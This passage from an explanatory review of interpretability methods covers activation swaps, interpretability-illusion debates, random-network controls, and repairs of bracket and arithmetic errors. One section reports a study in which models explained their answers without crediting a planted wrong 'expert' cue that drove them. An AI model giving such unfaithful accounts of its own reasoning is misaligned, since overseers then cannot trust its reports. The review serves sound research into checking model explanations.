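The swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model's answer changes from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the expected answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are more informative than a few chosen successes, and they show that the method often fails.

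The direction for "ant" might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which is evidence that the animal is a real intermediate step. The swap of Texas for California could have the same problem.

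In another control, they represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it, instead of using the lens. They split this representation into a part built from a few of the lens's directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The lens's directions for the two words | 60% |
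| The part built from the lens's directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens's directions held at their original values | 6% |

The first part accounts for only about 10–15% of the variance in the representation but produces most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the lens's directions.

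A word in the readout may still play no part in the task. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the middle layers whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model continued the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

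Gurnee and colleagues also removed the 10 most active of these directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to write next. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and ordinary multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the text then contained the intermediate results.

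Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations with the brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The interventions don't depend on this comparison.

As a symbolic description, the readout is easy to read but incomplete, because it lists words without the connections between them. It can show "spider" but not how the model gets from there to 8. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of Opus 4.5's readout in that order. A person can follow those steps but can't see how the model adds 4 and 17. The method also works only for concepts that are single tokens, and the lens's most active directions never account for more than about 10% of the variance in the activations. Much of what a model does, including deciding where to break a line of text, lies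 outside those directions.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Anthropic published code for making attribution graphs of open models in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library can also set features to chosen values to check a circuit. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have collaborated on replications and extensions. This work extends the evidence beyond one company's models, but it is not fully independent because Anthropic took part.

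Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the 2026 study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 25 words active at a time are redundant, so the set may amount to only about six coherent ideas. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicates some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a smaller example on an open model. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can test whether the methods work on other models but can't rerun the Dallas or addition experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

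## When does a passed intervention test fail to prove the description?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" is good evidence of an intermediate step only because a control made it unlikely that the researchers had inserted the answer directly. Other intervention tests need controls too, because a network can give the predicted output after a swap even if the description is wrong.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

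Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate how a patch can work through a normally inactive route, with a network of three hidden units that copies its input:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds $x$, but it is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant because its value is 0 for every input, although changing that value would change the output.

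If a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the third unit's value from a run on 5, the output changes to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, also changes the output to 5. This patch takes the difference between the two runs from the disconnected first unit and writes half of it into the dormant second unit. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction therefore passes the same test as the third unit, although it has no part in the network's ordinary computation.

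Language models can contain many such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small reduces 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected from its output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for any direction that produces the right output, so it may combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues checked whether this happens on the sentences about John and Mary, where GPT-2 Small has to work out whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to learn one direction for this variable in layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, and tested both on new names and sentences. The table shows how often each patch changed the answer and how far it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference, where 100% means no preference is left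 on average.

| What they patched | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the preference, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the researchers remove the part of it that cannot reach the output. The residual stream direction passes both checks. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected from the output, so for the second check the researchers removed the part that the name mover heads don't read. They could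 find an effective MLP direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that these directions reflect how networks represent information and are not illusions. They argue that the check for a disconnected part is too strict because it would reject even the third unit of the toy network. In their calculation, removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

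That calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along the whole line it spans requires rescaling it to length 1, which makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The misleading direction also gives 5 under the rescaled check, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the check is too strict or too lenient. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

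The objections to the language model experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's behaviour doesn't change. This is a fair warning about the measure, but it doesn't apply to GPT-2 here, because the model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower that to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would change the answer.

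Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that makes the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction fits a trivial symbolic model, "always return the source's answer", and will probably fail on other facts. They would train each direction on many examples and test it on different ones.

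Despite their dispute, the two groups agree on a lot. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Neither group would accept the MLP direction as the place where GPT-2 stores the position of a name. A researcher can catch most such cases by testing on new examples, patching the whole component for comparison, and removing the disconnected part of the direction.

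### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS searches only for linear maps between a symbolic variable and a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they call reasonable. Passing the test would then give no information about the network.

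In the task with two pairs of shapes, suppose some layer still encodes all four shapes and the network hasn't compared any of them yet. A flexible enough map can compute whether the first two shapes match and use the result as the value of the variable. To change that value from "match" to "no match", it rewrites the activations so that they encode a different second shape. The later layers process the edited shapes and give the output that the algorithm predicts. Every swap succeeds, even though the map computed the comparison and the network had not yet done so at that layer. Another map could make every swap succeed for a different algorithm that solves the task.

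This argument also applies to untrained networks, as long as their activations still distinguish one input from another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites Sutter and colleagues' finding that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations even for networks with random weights.

Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that the model stores its variables linearly, and may miss any that it stores in another way. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity once more flexible maps are allowed. This makes the non-linear maps' better scores in the BlackboxNLP shared task harder to interpret, because those maps may have found variables that linear maps missed, or may have computed part of the answer themselves.

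One reply is to keep the maps simple and test them on new cases. A rotation can recombine quantities already in the activations, but it can't look up a fact or compute whether two arbitrary shapes match. If a rotation passes, the network must therefore have done more of the computation itself. Testing on new cases reveals when a map has memorised its training examples, as it did for the random network in the Alpaca study.

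Testing on new cases does not remove the need for simple maps. A flexible map that has learned to compare shapes will also compare shapes it hasn't seen, so it could pass on new cases even if the network never makes the comparison. The reply therefore depends on the assumption that models store information linearly, or on some other assumption about how they encode it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without such an assumption.

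### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Even linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose one layer of the three-number adder holds the numbers in separate neurons, and the next layer adds all three at once. The base input is (1, 3, 5) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Swapping the direction for the sum of the first two numbers changes the neurons to (3.5, 5.5, 5), and the output is 14. Swapping the direction for the sum of the last two changes them to (1, 4.5, 6.5), and the output is 12. Each output matches the prediction of one of the two rival accounts, and both accounts would pass for every other pair of inputs too. Yet the network never computes either partial sum. The researcher could discover that by swapping the first number alone, which works in this layer but would fail in a layer that kept only the sum of the first two.

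*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* exhaustively searched toy networks and, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even after the researchers kept only those that were faithful and as small as possible. High interchange accuracy for one account also doesn't rule out high accuracy for an incompatible one.

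*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit the data equally well. This mainly affects probes and similar methods, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Interventions are mainly affected by the other cause, overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The remedy there is a more targeted experiment.

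The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two units copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

The usual circuit test sets everything outside the proposed circuit to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass perfectly, and preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. A researcher can rule out {B} by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. The same experiment on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}.

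Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention because it gives A the value it has on the other input. It separates accounts that ablation cannot, which is a good reason to prefer interchange tests. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways, especially if a pathway is redundant only in some contexts. The paper recommends that, until they find such an intervention, researchers report every account that fits, such as "either pathway suffices", instead of choosing one.

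### Findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods that were common at the time. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

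*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar results for language models and other networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have all produced plausible findings in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes only the simplest cases. In other cases, the effect is large compared with chance but also appears in an untrained network.

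The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ is the score on copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[T^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\right]}{B+1}$$

The score can be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness or an interchange accuracy. With 100 copies, the p-value is about 0.01 if none matches the trained network's score, and about 0.07 (7/101) if six do. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none matches, and researchers don't have to retrain the model.

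Comparing BERT with 100 copies that had random weights changed the results of a standard probing experiment. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than chance, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. A word often reveals its own part of speech, and this information survives a pass through random layers.

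In the third experiment, training made a clear contribution. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The embeddings of the place names alone explained about 45% of the variance. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, while the last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

All three demonstrations use probes, so they don't indicate how many published intervention results would survive the same comparison with a random network. The paper also calls this comparison a low bar. Beating a random network shows that the method has found something learned, but two incompatible accounts of the trained network could both beat one. The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured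 errors and how uncertain their results are. Researchers usually report interchange accuracy, for instance, as a single number, although it comes from a sample of swaps and often from a search with random elements. A researcher could still choose the questions to favour one account, but readers would see the choice.

### Effects that do not depend on the named variable

A patch may also change the output for reasons unrelated to the variable it is named after. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines this problem in models that explain an answer they have already given. The planted-hint studies showed that such explanations often omit a cause of the answer. We can't tell from the text whether the model ignores that cause while writing the explanation or uses it without mentioning it.

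Eftekharizadeh took 2,116 multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark and put a sentence before each: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The option X was always wrong. The size of the cue's effect is

$$P(\text{answer} = X \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{answer} = X \mid \text{no cue})$$

The subtraction is necessary because the models chose that option about 22% of the time anyway. The cue raised the rate by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh later tested a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, in which the cue raised the rate by only 29.7 points.

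Eftekharizadeh then asked the model why it had chosen X. The explanations credited the cue in at most 1.8% of items for three of the four models, and in 6.4% for Qwen3-8B. Eftekharizadeh checked these rates by hand and found only 8 missed mentions among 8,464 explanations, seven of them because the explanation reached its 48-token limit just before naming the expert. Longer explanations might have mentioned the cue somewhat more often.

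The cue is known to cause the wrong answers, so it is a good test case for three common kinds of evidence that a model uses a variable: a few components account for the effect, activations copied from one run into another change the second run's output, or a direction in the activations encodes the variable. Eftekharizadeh set the controls and pass marks before looking at the final test data.

The evidence from components was the weakest. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of the cue's effect on the *answer*, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same types and layers. For the *explanation*, this ratio was 1.85 on a separate set of questions, below the required 2.0, and the effect was too small compared with its variation.

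### Three controls for a named variable

An intervention test must separate the general effect of patching from the effect of the specific activations copied. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained, which shifted the probabilities of the explanation's next word by 0.194. Copying from a run whose cue named a different wrong option shifted them by 0.189, so nearly any activation would have had this effect. Compared with a neutral sentence of the same length as the cue, the part of the effect that depended on the cue was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). Activations from a run whose cue named an option that didn't exist had an effect ten times as large as the real ones.

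**Scrambling the labels.** Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that encodes which option the cue names. The method treats the activation for question $i$ with cue $c$ as a sum:

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ depends on the question, $\beta_c$ on the option that the cue names, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is whatever is left over. Comparing the same question under two cues cancels $\alpha_i$, and the difference between two values of $\beta$ gives a direction for exchanging one option for the other. The control repeats the whole procedure after randomly relabelling the options for each question, so the resulting direction carries no consistent information about the cue. If $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ that of the scrambled one, then

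$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

is the share of the effect that doesn't depend on the labels. To pass, a result needs an effect that is clearly different from zero and an upper confidence limit for $R$ below 0.5. The control's own effect must also be close to zero.

Interventions on two directions of equal length can change the activations by very different amounts, because the change depends on how much of each direction is present in the activations. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how far each intervention moved the activations.

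The table shows the results for the learned directions. An effect of 1 would mean the intervention changed the explanation's next-word probabilities as much as changing the cue itself did. Readability is how much of the variance in the differences between cues the method predicts on new questions, expressed as a share.

| Model | Readability | Effect of erasing the direction | Effect of replacing its value | Outcome |
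|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | −0.00001 | 0.0001 | Negligible effect, unequal edits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.96 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Scrambled labels reproduce most of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Replacement passes, unequal edits |

The strongest effect was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B, but directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it with edits of about the same size. The original direction encodes the cue almost perfectly, and its effect exceeded that of random directions with a similar geometry in all three repetitions. A researcher who had used only the random directions would therefore have reported that the explanation depends on the cue. The scrambled control is imperfect because relabelling also changes which pairs of options the method compares. The effect itself is small, at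 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue.

### One ambiguous pass, and what a failure means

Llama-3.2-1B met every condition when Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value. The effect was 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075) and exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. A larger edit might have a larger effect regardless of what the direction encodes. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass because the rules didn't limit differences in edit size, but doesn't take it as clear evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

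A second ambiguity arises because the answer in the prompt stays at X when the cue changes from X to another option, so the cue also goes from agreeing with the answer to contradicting it. The model might respond to the disagreement rather than to the option the cue names. This affects every result in the study, and an experiment would have to vary the named option and the disagreement separately to distinguish their effects.

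Results from the same model show why it is useful to fix the rules in advance. On an earlier set of questions, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final test set, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. The first result would have looked like a discovery if Eftekharizadeh had stopped there.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed tests that use of the cue is "not established" rather than absent. Each directional intervention changed one direction at one token position, in a layer chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. In three of the models that was layer 2 or 3, close to the cue's own words. A variable may be easiest to read long before the model uses it. The cue sentence also stays in the prompt while the model explains itself, so later tokens can attend to it directly. Editing a single position might therefore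 change little even in a model whose explanations depend heavily on the cue. The model could also store the cue non-linearly, or use components that the study didn't test.

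## How have bracket, arithmetic and reasoning errors been diagnosed and repaired?

A developer can use an explanation of an error before anyone has proved every part of it, by making the repair it suggests and checking whether the errors stop. Researchers have tried this with miscounted closing brackets, wrong steps in written calculations, and answers that change when someone rewords the question. The models they repaired had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the results ranged from an almost complete fix to a barely noticeable improvement.

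### Why models miscount closing brackets

A model should complete a line of Python such as `print(str(str(454` with three closing brackets. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lines like this with one to four open brackets. The models' vocabularies have single tokens for `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so each answer is one token. Every model was right at least 99% of the time with one or two brackets, but most had trouble with more.

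| Model | Three brackets (% right) | Four brackets (% right) | Reliable heads / all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 0 | 1 / 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93 | 0 | 2 / 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88 | 0 | 4 / 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0 | 4 / 1,200 |
| Llama2-7B | 100 | 1 | 2 / 1,024 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98 | 87 | 7 / 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100 | 83 | 4 / 1,024 |

For the last column, Rai and colleagues multiplied each attention head's output separately by the matrix that produces the model's logits, and counted the head as right if the correct token scored at least as high as the other three. A head that always favoured `)` would score 100% on lines with one open bracket, so high accuracy on one kind of line is weak evidence that a head counts brackets. They call a head's mechanism sound only if the head is at least 70% accurate for more than one number of brackets.

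One head in CodeLlama's layer 30 was almost 100% accurate for all four numbers, while the whole model averaged 96%. The comparison slightly favours the head, which only had to rank four tokens, while the model had to choose from its entire vocabulary. Still, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer despite containing a head that almost always identified the right one.

MLP neurons are less reliable because each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. One CodeLlama neuron has an average multiplier of −1.04 when one bracket is open, which favours `)`. When four are open, the average is 1.29, which favours both the correct `))))` and the incorrect `)))`. Most components of both kinds do something similar, and Rai and colleagues found none with high precision. They conclude that the models make these errors because many unreliable components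 outweigh a few reliable ones.

### Amplifying the reliable heads

The repair, RASTEER, is based on this diagnosis. It ranks heads first by how many of the four kinds of line they handle accurately, then by their F1 score for promoting the right token. It multiplies the output of the top-ranked heads by a number α between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen using separate examples. It amplifies the same heads at every token because a developer can't know in advance where a bracket will be needed.

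Suppose the selected heads give the right token a lead of $s$ over its closest rival, and everything else in the model gives the rival a lead of $f$. If the contributions simply add up, the right token's lead changes from

$$s - f \quad\text{to}\quad \alpha s - f$$

With $s = 5$ and $f = 6$, any multiplier α above 1.2 corrects the answer. In this simplified model, a multiplier of at most 2 can only correct errors in which $f$ is less than twice $s$. The actual effect is less predictable because the amplified output also changes what later layers compute.

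Amplifying five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines with three brackets, and amplifying ten did the same on lines with four. Amplifying 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every kind of line, except GPT-2 Small on lines with four brackets. Amplifying 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL had no effect on lines with three brackets.

Each kind of line had 150 test examples that differed only in a three-digit number, so each jump from 0% to 100% may come from correcting a single mistake that the model made 150 times. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

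The repair also supports only part of the diagnosis. The researchers observed components by reading their outputs, but intervened only by amplifying them. The experiment shows that certain heads can supply the right answer when their influence grows. The paper does not report weakening the unreliable components, which would directly test the claim that they cause the errors. It also does not explain how the reliable heads obtain the number of open brackets. CodeLlama's best head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open, but Rai and colleagues deliberately did not reconstruct the underlying calculation.

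Two further results suggest the account is incomplete. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads gave about 100% on four brackets, so a successful repair doesn't identify a unique mechanism. The method also fixed GPT-2 Medium but not GPT-2 Small, although their heads had nearly the same F1 scores. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to "an unexplored factor".

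The researchers also tried amplifying heads ranked by activation patching. This worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters but not in smaller ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to patching because patching needs prompts that the model answers correctly, so it could not provide a four-bracket circuit for any GPT-2 model. However, a follow-up experiment showed that amplifying a head can reduce accuracy even if the head is important to the computation, which better data would not fix. Amplifying ten of RASTEER's heads in GPT-2 Medium gave about 100% accuracy, but adding five heads that patching had found at earlier token positions reduced it to 4%.

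### Side effects on code and a trial on arithmetic

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, was used to test for side effects. With 20 heads amplified, the number of problems solved rose from 19 to 28 for Llama2 and from 17 to 18 for Pythia, and fell from 50 to 49 for CodeLlama. The paper doesn't report whether Llama2's improvement came from fewer bracket errors. With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The GPT-2 models, which had some of the largest gains on brackets, solve no HumanEval problems, so the benchmark can't detect damage to them.

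Rai and colleagues also applied the method to arithmetic with two numbers. They ranked the heads again for this task, so the experiment tested whether the procedure transfers rather than the bracket heads themselves. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication and from 19.91% to 34.75% on division. Llama3-8B, which already scored 74 to 88%, gained 0.1 to 6 points depending on the operation. GPT-2 XL improved only on division, by 4 points. The gains fit the view that models do arithmetic by combining many loose heuristics, but Pythia still got about two thirds of its multiplications and divisions wrong.

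### Detecting wrong steps from attribution graphs

Bracket errors are easy to recognise, whereas a wrong step in a long calculation may look like any other. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect such steps in Llama 3.1 8B from attribution graphs. They worked as follows:

1. Have the model solve a problem in writing, and split its solution into steps such as "5 + 9 = 14".
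2. Make an attribution graph for the last token of each step.
3. Summarise the graph in statistics, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

The problems were logical expressions made of "True" and "False", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. For the first two, the researchers kept a step only if a larger language model and a program that checked the calculation agreed on whether it was right. For GSM8K they relied on the larger model. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because later steps may calculate correctly from wrong numbers.

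The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, was 92.47% on arithmetic. The best method without graphs, which uses the model's final logits, scored 76.45%. On GSM8K, the figures were 70.17% and 62.55%.

Even a score of 92% leads to many false alarms when errors are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, so 10,000 steps would include about 120 errors. To catch 114 of them (95%), the classifier would also flag 37% of the correct steps, or about 3,660. About 3% of its warnings would be correct. Zhao and colleagues don't propose the classifier as a practical checker, because making a graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more computation than other methods.

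The classifier also transfers poorly from one kind of problem to another, as these AUROC percentages show:

| Tested on | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best without graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 | 62.55 |

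Training on arithmetic didn't help enough to beat the simpler method on word problems, and two of the combinations did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues infer that each task has its own patterns of error. Training on all three tasks at once largely solves the problem for those tasks, but a developer would still need labelled errors for each new task.

Some of the signal may have little to do with a faulty calculation. When the researchers made the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question, the AUROC was still 85.95% on arithmetic and 70.32% on GSM8K. This graph can't contain a calculation that hasn't happened yet, but it might reflect a bad plan or just a difficult next step. The shape of the graph contributed least of the three groups of statistics. Leaving it out lowered the arithmetic result only to 90.89%, while leaving out the strength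 and influence of features lowered it to 88.31%.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies similar statistics to Llama-3 8B answering questions from supplied documents. Correct answers had deeper graphs that drew more evenly on the evidence. As with the reasoning steps, these differences can help predict errors without identifying their cause.

### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues intervened on the model, but they report only two cases. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first, which led to 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and the graph contained a highly active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. They set this feature to zero and had the model write the step again. It wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right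 answer, 147.

In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model instead multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

Both edits were based on a readable hypothesis about what went wrong, and both produced the expected change. The study doesn't establish a causal role for the error patterns, although Zhao and colleagues, who call it exploratory, claim that it does. The classifier learned from statistics such as the number of active features, but the edits changed single features that the researchers selected by meaning. A last-layer feature might also do little more than make the word "Multiply" likely at the start of a step. If so, suppressing that word might have corrected the first answer without changing how the model represented the expression.

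The paper doesn't report how many edits the researchers tried, whether changing an equally active but unrelated feature would have worked, or how the same edits affect expressions the model already gets right. Without this information, the two corrections are a promising demonstration, but they can't be used to estimate how often such edits repair errors.

### When rewording a question changes the answer

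Llama-3-8B sometimes solves a word problem written with "$5" but fails the same problem written with "5 dollars". In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K by changing either the characters' names or the number format. Mistral-7B got the original right and the reworded version wrong in 45.1% of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8%. Changing the number format caused about twice as many of these failures as changing names.

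The figures may overstate the effect of the wording. They include answers that changed from right to wrong but not from wrong to right, so they don't show how much accuracy fell overall. Some of the answers could have changed because the models are inconsistent on hard problems after any small change.

For 60 failures per model, Han and colleagues copied activations from the run on the original question into the run on the reworded one, a layer at a time. They also removed the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn. Based on the results, they gave each model's failures one of three labels:

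- **Localised (Llama-3):** patching a single layer restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases.
- **Distributed (Mistral):** patching worked in only 3 cases, and removing attention corrected more answers than removing MLPs (27 against 21).
- **Entangled (Qwen):** patching never worked, and removing MLPs corrected more answers than removing attention (29 against 24).

The distinction between distributed and entangled failures depends on differences of five or six cases out of 60, which could easily be chance. Qwen's score of zero is also odd, because patching every differing token in the earliest layer would nearly recreate the original question, which the model should answer correctly. The patch may have covered only some of the differing tokens, or the tokens may not have lined up after "$5" became "5 dollars". Either problem would make a failure look less localised than it is.

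Han and colleagues predicted that localised failures would be the easiest to repair. They tried retraining a few selected layers, and steering with the average difference between activations for the original and reworded questions. On Qwen they also tried ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to an MLP's weights.

| Model and type of failure | Retraining selected layers | Steering | ROME weight edit |
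|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, localised | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | Not tried |
| Qwen, entangled | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | −2 of 180 (−1.1%) |
| Mistral, distributed | 15 of 305 (4.9%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | Not tried |

The order is as predicted, but with only one model of each type, any other difference between the models could explain it. A two-proportion test suggests that the gap in steering between Llama-3 and Mistral is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004), but the gap between Llama-3 and Qwen could be (p ≈ 0.09). ROME made Qwen slightly worse, and most of the answers after editing were malformed. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that entangled failures resist local edits to the weights, but they didn't try ROME on Llama-3, so they haven't shown that localised failures respond to them.

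Llama-3's results also show that a successful diagnosis may not lead to an effective repair. Patching corrected 72% of the tested failures, but it uses activations from the model's successful run on the same problem in its original wording. A deployed model has only the user's wording, so it can't use those activations. Steering, which applies an average correction instead, corrected 12%.

Even the 12% recovery may not depend entirely on the diagnosis. The model had solved each of these problems when worded differently, so it may often have been close to the right answer, and an arbitrary disturbance might have corrected some of the failures. The removal experiments make this plausible, because deleting an entire MLP output in some layer corrected between 35% and 77% of the failures, depending on the model. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the recovery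 depends on the diagnosis, but Han and colleagues report no such comparison. Except for the failed weight edit, they also don't say whether the repairs harmed answers that had been right.

### How readable and how causal the diagnoses are

| Error | What a person can read | What interventions support | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Unreliable components outweigh a few reliable heads | Amplifying those heads restores the right token | Nearly all, on template prompts |
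| Reasoning steps | A label, "multiplication", for single features | Changing the feature changed the next step | Two reported cases |
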